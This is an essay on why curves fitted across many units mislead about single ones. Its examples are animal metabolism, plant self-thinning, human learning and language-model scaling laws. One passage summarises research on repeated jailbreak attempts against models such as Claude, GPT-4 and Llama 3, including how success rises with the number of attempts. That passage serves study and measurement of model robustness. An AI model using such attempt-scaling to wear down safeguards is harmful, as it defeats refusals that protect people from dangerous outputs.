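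Neither side's results support forecasting a single city from the cross-sectional exponent alone. Marquis and Barthelemy criticise a 2010 study by Hankey and Marshall that combined population growth scenarios with cross-sectional relations to forecast greenhouse gas emissions and distances travelled. By the defenders' formula, such a forecast also needs an estimate of how emissions at a given city size will change over time. Marquis and Barthelemy make an exception for cases where large units are nearly scaled-up versions of small ones, such as Kleiber's law, which relates the metabolic rate of animals to their body mass.

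## Animals and plants: size across species and size during growth

Marquis and Barthelemy exempt Kleiber's law from their criticism because the networks that carry blood and air have broadly similar geometry in related animals of different sizes. If so, the curve across species might also describe how one animal's metabolic rate, the energy it uses per unit of time at rest, changes as it grows. Biologists have measured metabolic rate both across species and during growth.

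Before Kleiber's *Body size and metabolism* (1932), the usual view, dating from 1839, was that metabolic rate is nearly proportional to body surface. Surface rises as the square of length and mass as the cube, so this view implies that metabolic rate rises as mass to the power 2/3. Kleiber's data on mammals suggested a higher exponent, and 3/4 became the standard. *Coevolution of body size and metabolic rate in vertebrates* (Kozłowski, Konarzewski and Czarnoleski, 2020) attributes this choice partly to 3/4 being easy to use on a slide rule. An animal 10,000 times as heavy as another uses 1,000 times as much energy if the exponent is 3/4, and 464 times as much if it is 2/3.

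Biologists still argue over the exponent. Farrell-Gray and Gotelli (2005), in *Allometric Exponents Support a 3/4-Power Scaling Law*, defended 3/4 with 22 published exponents. Glazier (2005), in *Beyond the ‘3/4-power law’*, cites an older compilation of 146 exponents for various groups of animals and single-celled organisms. Those exponents average 0.738, but only about half lie between 0.7 and 0.8.

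### Three kinds of slope

Allometry is the study of how traits scale with body size. *Variation in the ontogenetic allometry of horn length in bovids* defines three kinds. Evolutionary allometry compares the averages of different species or populations. Static allometry compares individuals of one population at the same age or stage. Ontogenetic allometry compares measurements at different ages, and it gives a trajectory if researchers follow the same individuals.

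Few studies of metabolism follow the same individuals over time. Norin and Gamperl (2018), in *Metabolic scaling of individuals vs. populations*, measured 68 cunner, a coastal fish, five times over ten months. The exponent relating resting metabolic rate to body mass averaged 0.89 across the fish on a single date and 0.74 within individual fish. With all dates pooled, it was 0.82. For a fish whose mass increases tenfold, the single-date exponent predicts a 7.8-fold rise in metabolic rate, while the average exponent within fish predicts a 5.5-fold rise.

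Each fish's own slope would be flatter than the slope across fish if metabolic rate at a given mass fell as the fish aged. This would be the opposite of the effect of rising pay in growing cities. The difference could also arise if fish with a high metabolism grow faster and so are the larger ones at any date. However, Norin and Gamperl mention a few studies, mainly of birds, that found the opposite, with a steeper slope within individuals than between them.

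### Exponents within species

Most other exponents within species come from animals of different sizes and often different ages, so they mix differences between individuals with changes during growth. James Brown, Brian Enquist and Geoffrey West claimed that most of these exponents are statistically compatible with 3/4. Glazier checked the claim by compiling 642 of them, for 218 species, and found that half were not compatible with 3/4.

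Brown and colleagues had also argued that exponents within species are unreliable because the animals differ too little in size. Glazier therefore looked separately at the 77 exponents from samples in which mass varied at least a hundredfold, and 73 percent of them differed significantly from 3/4. This is evidence against blaming the departures on sparse data, but the percentage does not measure how far the exponents are from 3/4, because smaller departures can be statistically significant in bigger samples.

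Some departures are large, with exponents ranging from 0.38 to 1.11 in mammals and from 0.27 to 1.26 in lizards and snakes. Among invertebrates, the average exponent is 0.95 for 58 species that live in open water, such as jellyfish and krill, and 0.74 for 355 others. Metabolic rate is therefore almost proportional to mass in a typical open-water species.

The exponent can also change during life, as in three species from Glazier's review:

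| Animal | Exponent in young animals | Exponent in older animals |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow trout | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Hispid cotton rat | 1.11 | 0.48 |
| *Mesocyclops brasilianus*, a small crustacean | 1.08 | 0.56 |

At these exponents, doubling body mass multiplies metabolic rate by 2.2 in young cotton rats and by 1.4 in adults. Kleiber's exponent gives 1.7 for both. The exponent can also depend on temperature. In a common woodlouse, a single exponent of 0.69 fits animals of all sizes at 30 °C, but at 20 °C the exponent is 0.92 in small animals and 0.40 in large ones.

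Averaging over many species hides differences in how they scale. *Intraspecific Versus Interspecific Scaling of Metabolic Rate*, an analysis of more than 3,700 measurements, found no significant difference between the overall exponent within species and the exponent across species. Both were near 0.768. The paper attributes this agreement to averaging over groups that scale differently, and cites Glazier's open-water invertebrates as an example.

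### Why the line across species can have another slope

In *Energy Metabolism and Body Size. II. Dimensional Analysis and Energetic Non-Similarity*, Heusner (1982) described metabolic rate as rising with an exponent of 2/3 within each of seven mammal species, from mice to cattle. The constant a in y = a·x^b tended to be higher in larger species. A single line through all seven is therefore steeper than the line within any one species, as it was for the three labs when the richer ones led. In this account, the exponent of 3/4 arises from differences between species.

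Heusner looked for a similar pattern among the averages of 391 species in *Size and Power in Mammals* (1991). The pooled exponent was 0.710, but Heusner separated the data into a main group of 366 species and a group of 25 with much higher metabolic rates, mostly hoofed mammals and carnivores. The main group had an exponent of 0.677 and the smaller group 0.679, with the smaller group's line 2.6 times as high. The matching exponents are weaker evidence than they seem, because Heusner chose the 25 species for being far above the main line, and points chosen that way tend to form a band roughly parallel to it.

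Kozłowski and colleagues give a reason why constants might vary with size in the other direction. An animal with a high resting metabolism for its size has less energy left for growth and offspring. In their model, such a species evolves a smaller adult size, which makes the slope across species shallower than the average slope within them. Heusner's seven mammals show the opposite, so the model cannot be the full explanation. But it identifies a source of selection bias. If metabolic rate influences how large a species becomes, then body mass is not an independent cause of metabolic rate.

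### The self-thinning rule

When plants of the same age grow close together, some die as the others get larger. Ecologists call this self-thinning. In 1963, Kyoji Yoda and colleagues proposed that the average mass of the survivors, w, depends on their number per unit of area, N:

w = c·N^(−3/2)

Pretzsch (2005), in *Species-specific allometric scaling under self-thinning*, gives the reasoning. If a plant keeps the same shape as it grows, its mass rises as the cube of its width, and the ground it covers rises as the square. In a fully covered stand with N plants per unit area, each plant covers 1/N of that area, so width is proportional to N^(−1/2) and mass to N^(−3/2). After half the plants die, the survivors should be 2.83 times as heavy on average, and the whole stand 1.41 times as heavy.

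The rule described the path of each stand, but part of its support came from a line with slope −3/2 through pooled data on many species. By the early 1980s, some ecologists considered it a true law. Weller (1987), in *A Reevaluation of the -3/2 Power Rule of Plant Self-Thinning*, re-examined 63 data sets on individual populations that others had cited as evidence for the rule.

Weller first replaced average mass on the vertical axis with total mass per unit of area, for which the rule predicts a slope of −1/2 against density. Average mass is total mass divided by the number of plants, so plotting it against density puts the number of plants on both axes. If total mass stayed constant while plants died, average mass would still follow a perfect line with slope −1. Weller also replaced ordinary regression, which assumes that only the vertical measurement has errors, with principal components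 analysis, which allows for errors in both.

In 19 of the 63 data sets, total mass and density were not significantly correlated. In 20, the slope differed significantly from the rule's prediction. Slopes varied among groups of plants and among stands of the same species, and in forest trees they were correlated with shade tolerance. Yet the combined data for all populations fitted −3/2.

Weller (1985), in *A mathematical and statistical analysis of the -3/2 power rule of self-thinning*, had already called the pooled line "a trivial geometric consequence of packing objects onto a surface". Weller (1989), in *The interspecific size-density relationship among crowded plant stands*, explains the line by an average plant's mass per unit of volume it occupies and its height relative to its width. The product of these two properties determines the constant c in the formula.

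A change in c affects the slope of one stand much more than the slope of the pooled line, because one stand covers a much narrower range of densities. Suppose half the plants in a stand die while the survivors become relatively taller, raising c by 20 percent. Average mass then rises 3.39-fold, and the stand's slope is −1.76. If c falls by 20 percent instead, the slope is −1.18. In a pooled dataset that runs from dense herbs to sparse trees, with densities spanning a factor of a million, the same 20 percent difference in c between the two ends would move the slope only to −1.51 or −1.48.

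### Forests observed for a century

Pretzsch followed single stands for much longer, using 28 unthinned forest plots in Germany, the oldest of which had been surveyed since 1870. The table shows the longest-observed plot of each species. Its last column combines the changes in tree number and trunk diameter with Pretzsch's measurements of how tree mass rises with diameter. In the beech plot, for example, average mass rose about 101-fold while the number of trees fell 24-fold, which gives a slope of −1.45.

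| Species | Period | Trees per hectare | Average trunk diameter (cm) | Approximate slope of average mass against density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common beech | 1870–1994 | 6,533 to 269 | 6.9 to 43.6 | −1.45 |
| Norway spruce | 1882–1990 | 3,528 to 508 | 13.5 to 47.3 | −1.72 |
| Scots pine | 1901–1995 | 5,104 to 456 | 7.8 to 28.3 | −1.23 |
| Common oak | 1934–1999 | 1,643 to 457 | 13.4 to 33.2 | −1.87 |

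Slopes also differ between stands of the same species. A second Scots pine plot, observed from 1899 to 1991, has a slope of −1.42. Pretzsch subtracted each plot's averages before estimating a slope for each species, and concluded that the slopes are specific to species. These estimates exclude 10 of the 28 plots because their paths were curved.

Pretzsch also tested a slope of −4/3, which Enquist and West's group derived from Kleiber's exponent. If a plant of mass w uses resources in proportion to w^(3/4) and the land supplies a fixed amount, then N·w^(3/4) is constant, where N is the number of plants per unit area, so w is proportional to N^(−4/3). Enquist and colleagues stressed that their model does not predict the paths of thinning stands, and Pretzsch complains that this makes the model hard to refute.

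One objection to Weller's counts is that some stands may not have been crowded enough for competition to kill plants, so their slopes would not test the rule. But in the main defence of the rule, *In Defence of the -3/2 Boundary Rule* (1995), Hamilton, Matthew and Lemaire accept that single stands do not necessarily follow a slope of −3/2 as they thin. They defend a more general rule about the upper limit on plant size at each density.

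Foresters now use such limits with slopes fitted locally. *Investigating the Self‐Thinning Rule in Plantation Forests* explains that a maximum-density line for a specific forest helps managers decide when to remove trees. *Effects of species mixing on maximum size–density relationships* fitted lines of tree number against trunk diameter to mixed forests dominated by Chinese fir. The slope was −1.28 in Fujian province and −1.48 in Jiangxi, compared with a standard value of −1.605 from 1933, but both uncertainty ranges include the standard value. Researchers also still use the theoretical slope to check computer models of the world's forests. In *Demography, dynamics and data*, the slopes differed between models, but their median was close to the theoretical slope.

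### Are large animals scaled-up small ones?

Kleiber's line would describe growth only if all species shared one constant and one exponent, and each animal kept that exponent for life. In Glazier's review, exponents differ between species and can change during an animal's life. The constants differ too. Kozłowski and colleagues cite species with the same average mass whose metabolic rates differ more than tenfold.

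Large mammals are not simply enlarged copies of small ones. Heusner defines animals as biologically similar if they have the same shape and density and the duration of processes such as heartbeats is proportional to body length. Metabolic rate in such animals would scale as body mass to the power 2/3, with the same constant for all of them, so an exponent of 3/4 across species rules out this similarity. An exponent of 2/3 would not prove it, because differently shaped objects can also produce that exponent. For example, a cube has more surface area than a sphere of the same volume, but in a mixed collection of cubes and spheres, surface area still rises as volume to the power 2/3, as long as shape is unrelated to size.

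Marquis and Barthelemy could reply that Kleiber's exponent would have a physical meaning even without exact similarity, as long as animals share the design of their distribution networks. This reasonably defends the law as a description of how species differ. It does not make the law a better guide to an animal's growth than the curves across cities are to a city's growth. Cotton rats keep the same circulatory design as they grow, yet their exponent is 1.11 when young and 0.48 in adulthood.

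### What the pooled line can predict

The pooled line gives a useful estimate of an unmeasured mammal's metabolic rate from its mass alone. Heusner's 391 species range from 2.5 grams to 3.7 tonnes, and the line accounts for 95 percent of the variance in the logarithm of metabolic rate. Estimates are typically off by a factor of about 1.5. Knowing the animal's group helps. Ten of the 15 even-toed hoofed mammals in the sample were on the upper line, so the pooled line would probably underestimate the rate for another one.

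Whether that error matters depends on the use. Kozłowski and colleagues consider an average line sufficient for estimating the energy that flows through a whole group of animals in a habitat, since the number of animals is very uncertain anyway. They consider it insufficient for studying how metabolism evolves, since each species' distance from the line is part of what needs explaining. For fish, Norin and Gamperl recommend higher exponents in studies of populations than in studies of individuals, but want the difference confirmed in other species first.

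## Averages of unlike curves: human practice and repeated attempts by language models

Cities and animals differ in size, so a curve drawn through many of them mixes differences between units with changes within each one. Psychologists who study learning can avoid this by giving everyone the same practice and averaging the results after each trial, so that the curve never compares people with different amounts of practice. But the average can still have a shape that no single learner's curve has.

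### How exponential learners add up to a power law

If each learner's errors fall exponentially, a learner with learning rate μ gets a share e^(−μt) of the test items wrong after t units of practice. Each further unit of practice removes the same proportion of the remaining errors, which is 63 percent when μ = 1.

*Power laws of learning and forgetting* (Murre and Chessa, 2011) derives the average when μ varies between people according to a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions for positive quantities. It has a shape a and a scale θ (theta), its mean is aθ, and its density is

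μ^(a−1)·e^(−μ/θ) / (Γ(a)·θ^a)

where Γ(a) is a constant that depends only on a. To get the mean error, multiply this density by e^(−μt) and integrate over all learning rates from zero up:

mean error = 1/(Γ(a)·θ^a) × ∫ μ^(a−1)·e^(−μ(t + 1/θ)) dμ

The integral has the same form as the one that makes the gamma density add up to 1, with t + 1/θ in place of 1/θ. It therefore equals Γ(a)/(t + 1/θ)^a, and after cancelling

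mean error = (1 + θt)^(−a)

When t is large, the mean error is close to (θt)^(−a), a power law with exponent −a. If a and θ are both 1, the mean error is 1/(1 + t).

| Units of practice | Error of a learner with the average rate (μ = 1) | Mean error of all learners | Share of all errors made by the slowest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 1 | 37% | 50% | 36% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 20% | 67% |
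| 9 | 0.01% | 10% | 89% |

Each learner's errors in this group fall by a constant proportion per unit of practice. Fast learners soon make very few errors, so slow learners account for a growing share of those that remain, and the mean falls by a smaller proportion with each unit. After nine units of practice, halving the mean error takes another ten units, while a learner with μ = 1 halves their errors every 0.69 units throughout.

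The mean curve is suited to predicting how many errors a whole class will make. It is a poor guide to one student, especially when learning rates vary widely. In the table, the standard deviation of the rates equals their mean. If it were a fifth of the mean (a = 25, θ = 0.04), the mean error after nine units would be 0.05 percent, much closer to the 0.01 percent of the learner with the average rate.

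Only the gamma distribution gives exactly this formula. But Murre and Chessa show that the mean error also approaches 1/t if the rates are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, or drawn from the upper half of a normal distribution centred on zero. In all three cases, some learners have rates very close to zero. If the slowest learner had a rate r above zero, the mean error could never exceed e^(−rt), and the power law would eventually break down. An experiment may end long before that. When Murre and Chessa simulated experiments with 20 learning episodes and a = θ = 1, a power function fitted the average better than an exponential once there were more than a few participants.

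Averaging also changes the shape of power functions. If each learner's error follows t^(−μ), and the exponents μ have a gamma distribution with shape a and scale θ, the mean error is (1 + θ·ln t)^(−a), because t^(−μ) equals e^(−μ·ln t). This mean falls more slowly than any power law. *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023) works through such cases.

### What a group curve can still test

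In 1956 the psychologist William Estes described which curves keep their form when researchers average them. The curve y = A + B·t² does, because the average is the same kind of curve with the average A and the average B. An exponential curve generally does not, because one of its parameters is in the exponent. Estes still thought group curves were useful, because a theory about individuals implies a shape for the average that an experiment can check. The check can rule out a theory but can't show which theory is right, since very different individual curves can have the same average.

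Taking logarithms before averaging avoids the distortion if the curves are exponential, because the logarithm of e^(−μt) is −μt, a straight line. Converting the average back from logarithms gives the geometric mean. In a 1962 experiment on short-term forgetting by Geoffrey Keppel and Benton Underwood, with ordinary averages over three successive trials, a power function accounts for 99 percent of the variance and an exponential for 92 percent. With geometric means, the power function accounts for 97 percent and the exponential for 99 percent. In four similar data sets, however, the choice of mean does not change which function fits better.

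Differences between people do not always create a false power law. In simulations with 20 people whose forgetting rates scatter around 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a power function fits the average best only 5 percent of the time. Random error in the scores can create a false power law more often, because scores cannot fall below zero and so the error pushes low scores up. With enough random error, a power function fits best in 97 percent of the same simulations.

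### The power law of practice

In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom gathered evidence that the time people need for a task falls as a power function of practice, a pattern that became known as the power law of practice. Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort challenged it in 2000 with 40 data sets from 24 experiments, containing 7,910 separate learning series from 475 people. An exponential function fitted better than a power function in every unaveraged data set, but averaging shifted the results toward the power function.

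Later work by the same group found that neither function is quite right, because both assume that improvement is fastest at the start and slows steadily. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) reports clear exceptions, in which people improve slowly at first. In most of the tasks examined, the results supported a delayed exponential, which allows for a slow start.

The power law has had a stronger defence for forgetting. In 1997, John Wixted and Ebbe Ebbesen replied to the averaging argument by fitting individual people's forgetting curves, and found that power functions described them much better than exponentials. Murre and Chessa cite an analysis of more than 200 forgetting studies, most of which averaged over participants, in which 1/(1 + t) matched the curves best. If individual forgetting were exponential, an average of this shape would require many people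 to forget almost nothing during the experiment, which Murre and Chessa find plausible when the experiment is short.

Even a power law in one person's data may come from averaging. Someone learning vocabulary finds some words easy and others hard. If errors on each word fall exponentially at that word's own rate, the person's overall error rate can follow a power law, by the same derivation with words in place of learners. The power law would then describe and forecast the overall error rate well, but it would not describe how the person learns any one word.

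Some individual curves are not smooth. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* describes a study of four tasks in which the group averages fitted a power law well, but a single smooth curve best described only 14 to 22 percent of participants, depending on the task. The others improved in stretches separated by sudden jumps, and the researchers fitted a separate power law to each stretch. The power law therefore still describes individuals within each stretch, but a forecast for one person would also have to predict the jumps.

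Charles Gallistel, Stephen Fairhurst and Peter Balsam made a stronger claim about animals in 2004. In several standard experiments with pigeons, rabbits, rats and mice, they found that individual animals switch abruptly from untrained to trained behaviour, and that the gradual learning curve in textbooks comes from averaging over animals that change at different times. If every animal jumps once from never responding to always responding, the average curve is the share of animals that have jumped. With the right spread of jump times, the share still to jump would be 1/(1 + t), the same as for the exponential learners in the table.

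Harris, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, fitted the kind of curve that Gallistel and colleagues had suggested to data from individual rats learning to approach a food tray. Responding often began late, but then rose fairly gradually. The data fitted equally well with a model in which learning grows exponentially and the rat responds only once learning passes a threshold. A late start in responding is therefore compatible with gradual learning.

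### Repeated attempts at a task

Language models are a cleaner case, because a researcher can have a model attempt the same problem thousands of times, starting afresh each time. If the model solves the problem with probability p on each attempt, it fails k independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. When p = 0.01, the chance that the problem is still unsolved is 37 percent after 100 attempts and 0.004 percent after 1,000.

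Now suppose p varies across tasks and is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The mean failure rate is

∫ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

with the integral running from 0 to 1. This is the exponential-learner example again. Writing (1 − p)^k as e^(−μk) gives μ = −ln(1 − p), and a uniform p makes μ follow a gamma distribution with a = θ = 1.

If we know only that a task comes from this collection, the mean is the right forecast for it. If the model has already failed such a task k times, the next attempt succeeds with probability 1/(k + 2), or 10 percent after eight failures. This probability falls because each failure makes it more likely that the task is one of the hard ones, even though the task's own p stays the same.

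Two groups found power laws of this kind in real data in 2024. Bradley Brown and colleagues gave models many attempts at mathematics problems, and John Hughes and colleagues made many attempts to jailbreak models, that is, to get them to comply with harmful requests they are trained to refuse. Both groups reported that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of the number of attempts. This quantity is almost equal to the failure rate when few tasks remain unsolved.

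*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examines the tasks individually. It covers Pythia, a family of small open language models, on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, and four larger systems, including versions of Claude and GPT-4, on 159 harmful requests. On every task, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as it must if attempts are independent, and the power law appeared only in the average across tasks.

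They also proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law k^(−b) for large k if and only if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). This is because the tasks still likely to be unsolved after k attempts are roughly those with p below 1/k. If the density is C·p^(b−1), the share of such tasks is (C/b)·k^(−b), so easy tasks do not affect the exponent. Ten times as many attempts cut the failure rate tenfold if b = 1, but only by half if b = 0.3.

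The theorem explains an exception that Hughes and colleagues found. For one version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, failure fell faster than any power law. Every harmful request succeeded against that model within the number of attempts they made, so there was no tail of very hard requests to slow the decline in average failure.

On any fixed benchmark, the power law would eventually stop holding if the attempts went on long enough. If the model can solve the hardest of 128 problems at all, the failure rate eventually falls exponentially at that problem's rate, and if it cannot, the failure rate levels off above zero. The power law describes only the range before this happens. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two reasons why so many benchmarks have the required spread of difficulty. Benchmark designers choose problems that are neither all easy nor all hard, and researchers are more likely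 to write about results that follow a neat law.

### Forecasting from the spread of difficulty

Knowing where the average comes from leads to a better forecasting method. The usual method calculates average success for small numbers of attempts and extends a straight line on logarithmic axes. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the success rates of the individual tasks, then use it to calculate the average after any number of attempts. Tasks with no successes still inform the fit, because even though 1,000 failures don't reveal a task's exact success rate, the number of such tasks indicates how much of the distribution lies close to zero.

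On artificial data with a known exponent, this method reduced the relative error in the exponent about tenfold, or gave the same accuracy with 100 to 10,000 times less computation. On the real data, with all the attempts available, the two methods gave similar exponents. So the gain is in forecasting from small samples, and its size was measured only on artificial data.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found faults in both methods. It notes that the points on the straight-line plot all come from the same attempts, although the regression treats them as independent. The early points can also come from a part of the curve that has not yet reached its long-run slope. Suppose the failure rate after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.2. It falls from 100 percent at one attempt to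 15 percent at ten, and a straight line through those two points predicts 0.4 percent at 1,000 attempts. The true figure is 2.6 percent, because by then the slowly falling term makes up nearly all of the failures.

In tests on mathematics problems, programming problems and harmful requests, straight-line forecasts often predicted success rates above 100 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues' method did better but consistently underestimated success at large numbers of attempts, because its grouping of tasks exaggerated the number of very hard ones. Kazdan and colleagues replaced the grouping with a beta-binomial model, which treats each task's p as a draw from a beta distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1, and uses the exact count of successes and attempts for each task. They also devoted more of their attempts to the hardest tasks. Their forecasts came closest to the results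 of 10,000 real attempts per task across models and datasets.

These forecasts depend on attempts being independent. If a model reads the error message from its last attempt and corrects its program, p changes between attempts and the formula no longer applies. Kazdan and colleagues also could not measure success rates below about one in 10,000, so a forecast for a billion attempts relies on the assumed shape of the distribution where there are no data.

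The exponent for repeated attempts depends on the tasks and on how good the model already is. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) analyses a simple mathematical model in which further training leaves fewer hard tasks, which changes the curve for repeated attempts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends a separate exponent for each kind of task, method of checking answers and way of using the extra computation. More attempts help little when a model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds, and help most when its success rate is in between.

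### Is smooth training loss an average too?

A language model's loss is an average over tokens from text that contains both common spellings and obscure facts. Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that the smooth decline in this loss is the sum of many separate steps. They suggested that a model acquires knowledge and skills in discrete pieces, called quanta, and learns the most frequently used ones first.

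The power law comes from how often text calls for each skill. Rank the skills from most to least used, and let the skill at rank k be needed for a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(1+α)). Learning a skill lowers the loss on those tokens by a fixed amount. A model that has learned the first n skills still has excess loss from all the others, and

sum of k^(−(1+α)) over all k > n ≈ n^(−α)/α

If each skill takes up a fixed number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α). For data, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) assumes that a model learns a skill only if it appears in the training text some minimum number of times. The number of skills learned from D different tokens is then proportional to D^(1/(1+α)), so the loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)).

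The refitted Chinchilla formula has an exponent of 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for tokens. Under this simple version, if the same minimum applied to those runs, the exponent for tokens should be 0.348/1.348, or about 0.26. The mismatch is evidence against this particular rule for how much data a skill needs, but not against the broader idea that the loss is a sum of steps.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted power laws on artificial tasks built to have separate skills. For real language models, they automatically grouped tokens by how the model would adjust its parameters to predict them, and found that the group sizes roughly followed a power law with the expected exponent. They call this result tentative. Their theory also assumes the power law in the frequencies. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) offers another possible source, in which the barriers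 a network must cross to learn something have exponentially distributed heights, so the waiting times follow a power law.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tested the idea on individual tokens, using more than 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They recorded the loss on the same tokens at many points in training and fitted each token's loss with

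loss ≈ final level + Δ·[1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve. Here τ is when the drop happens, Δ is its size and λ is its steepness. Typical tokens stayed at a high loss, dropped over a short period and then levelled off. In three runs that differed only in their random starting points, the same token dropped at about the same time, which suggests that the timing depends mainly on the token. Few tokens dropped late in training and many dropped early, with learning times following an approximate power law.

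The total loss is by definition the average of the token losses, so if the fitted curves match the tokens, their average has to match the total. In a more informative check, Wang and colleagues replaced each token's drop with the average drop, keeping only the token's own learning time, and still reproduced how fast the total loss was falling. The result held across 50 runs that varied the amount of training data and 60 that varied the size of the model. The shape of the total loss curve therefore depends mostly on when the token losses drop and very little on how each one drops.

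They also used the learning times to change a training run. Giving more weight to texts with many tokens whose loss was due to drop between steps 2,000 and 3,800 made the validation loss fall 11 percent faster. In a second experiment, they forecast the loss on each text with a power law. The loss on their single tokens does not follow one, but the loss on a text is already an average over many tokens.

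A model's loss can drop suddenly even when the learning behind it was gradual. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models trained on algorithmic problems gradually built up useful internal features, with little visible effect, before mastering the task all at once. Harris explains late-starting rats in a similar way. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the quantization model for treating skills as independent contributions, when some are combinations of others.

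The main consequence for forecasting is that a smooth loss curve can predict overall loss well without indicating when a model will acquire a particular skill. Measuring the loss separately for different groups of examples can show this. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues in which splitting the loss by type of example revealed breakthroughs that the average had hidden.

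### Domains that improve at different rates

Forecasters often care about something broader than one token, such as how well models handle law or Nigerian English. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, measured whether such areas improve together. They trained 255 models on three different datasets, with training compute from 10^18 to 10^20 operations. If the error in each of two areas follows a power law in compute F, the ratio of the errors does too:

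error in area 1 / error in area 2 = γ·F^(β₂ − β₁)

where β₁ and β₂ are the rates of improvement and γ sets the initial gap. The gap closes if the weaker area has the higher rate.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, the gap between humanities and science questions nearly closed. With one of the datasets, the loss on science and mathematics questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56 over the hundredfold increase in compute, while the loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to 1.61. These figures imply exponents of −0.098 and −0.146. The plain average of the two losses has an exponent of −0.124, which matches neither subject. If both trends continued, the loss on humanities questions would fall below the loss on science and mathematics questions at about 2 × 10^20 operations. That may not happen, because these power laws leave out the part of the loss that no model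 can remove, and that part may differ between subjects.

Results for varieties of English were mixed. The performance gap between American and Canadian English narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. The gap for Singaporean English stayed about the same, and the gaps for Nigerian and Sri Lankan English widened by up to 0.8 and 0.9 points. With one dataset, Nigerian and Singaporean English started within a point of each other, but by 10^20 operations models were about 5 percent worse on Nigerian English than on American and only 2 percent worse on Singaporean. Models improved faster on varieties with more English speakers online, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 across ten varieties.

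These differences are small, and over a hundredfold range the average is a reasonable guide to most varieties. They would matter more over a longer range, because areas that improve slowly account for a growing share of the remaining error, as slow learners do in a class. Suppose two areas start with equal errors, which fall with exponents of −0.1 and −0.3. The average at first falls with an exponent of −0.2, but after a millionfold increase in compute its exponent is only −0.11. The average also depends on the mix of text in the test. If people start using a model more in areas where it improves slowly, the average error they meet will rise even though the model has not changed.

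## Single training runs and the curve drawn through many of them

The loss of one training run is already an average over many tokens, and AI researchers also draw a lowest-loss curve through the losses of many runs. The curve gives the lowest loss that any run in the set reached at each level of training compute, and no single run follows it. Developers use it to decide how large their next model should be, and forecasters use it to predict how much additional compute will help.

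### Deriving the lowest-loss curve

In the basic loss formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, the reducible loss is the sum of the last two terms, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Since compute is about 6ND, a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot.

Suppose the developer makes the model 1 percent larger and cuts the data by 1 percent. The size term A/N^α falls by about α percent, and the data term B/D^β rises by about β percent. At the best split these changes cancel out, so

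α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

The ratio of the two terms is therefore the same at every budget, which means that both must fall by the same factor as compute C grows. If the best N grows as C^a, the best D grows as C^(1−a), and the terms fall as C^(−αa) and C^(−β(1−a)). Setting these exponents equal gives a = β/(α + β), and so

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) use the refitted Chinchilla constants to calculate an exponent of −0.178. Rounding α to 0.35 and β to 0.37 gives −0.18. At that exponent, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 0.66, provided the developer uses it to train a model 3.3 times as large on 3.1 times as much text.

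A single run normally keeps the number of parameters it started with, so only its data term can fall. When the model size is the best one for the compute used so far, the size term is 0.37/0.72, or 51.4 percent, of the reducible loss, and the data term is the other 48.6 percent. Training on ten times as much data then multiplies the data term by 10^(−0.37), or 0.43, and leaves the size term unchanged. The reducible loss falls to 0.514 + 0.486 × 0.43 = 0.72 of its earlier value.

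| Compute, relative to the point of contact | Reducible loss of the single run | Reducible loss on the lowest-loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.65 | 1.51 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.29 |

The run touches the curve at one point and lies above it everywhere else. At that point, the reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.18 along both the run and the curve. The run's exponent is 0.18 there because the data term falls with an exponent of 0.37 but makes up only 48.6 percent of the reducible loss (0.37 × 0.486 = 0.18). The run is steeper than the curve before that point and flatter after it.

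The difference is small in loss but large in compute. By the refitted formula, Chinchilla's loss is 1.97. Training it on ten times more data would give 1.93, while spending the same compute on a new model of the best size would give 1.92. A new model of the best size would need only 6.2 times Chinchilla's compute to match the longer run, and about 40 times to match what Chinchilla could reach with unlimited data. The bottom rows of the table are less certain because they involve extreme ratios of data to parameters, where Videau and colleagues found the formula wrong by up to several percent.

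The curve is still the right guide for choosing the next run. A developer with a larger budget can still choose the size of its next model, and every point on the curve is a run that somebody could plan. A curve across cities cannot help a mayor in this way, because the city already exists. Kaplan and colleagues mention that adding parameters during training might keep even a single run on the curve throughout.

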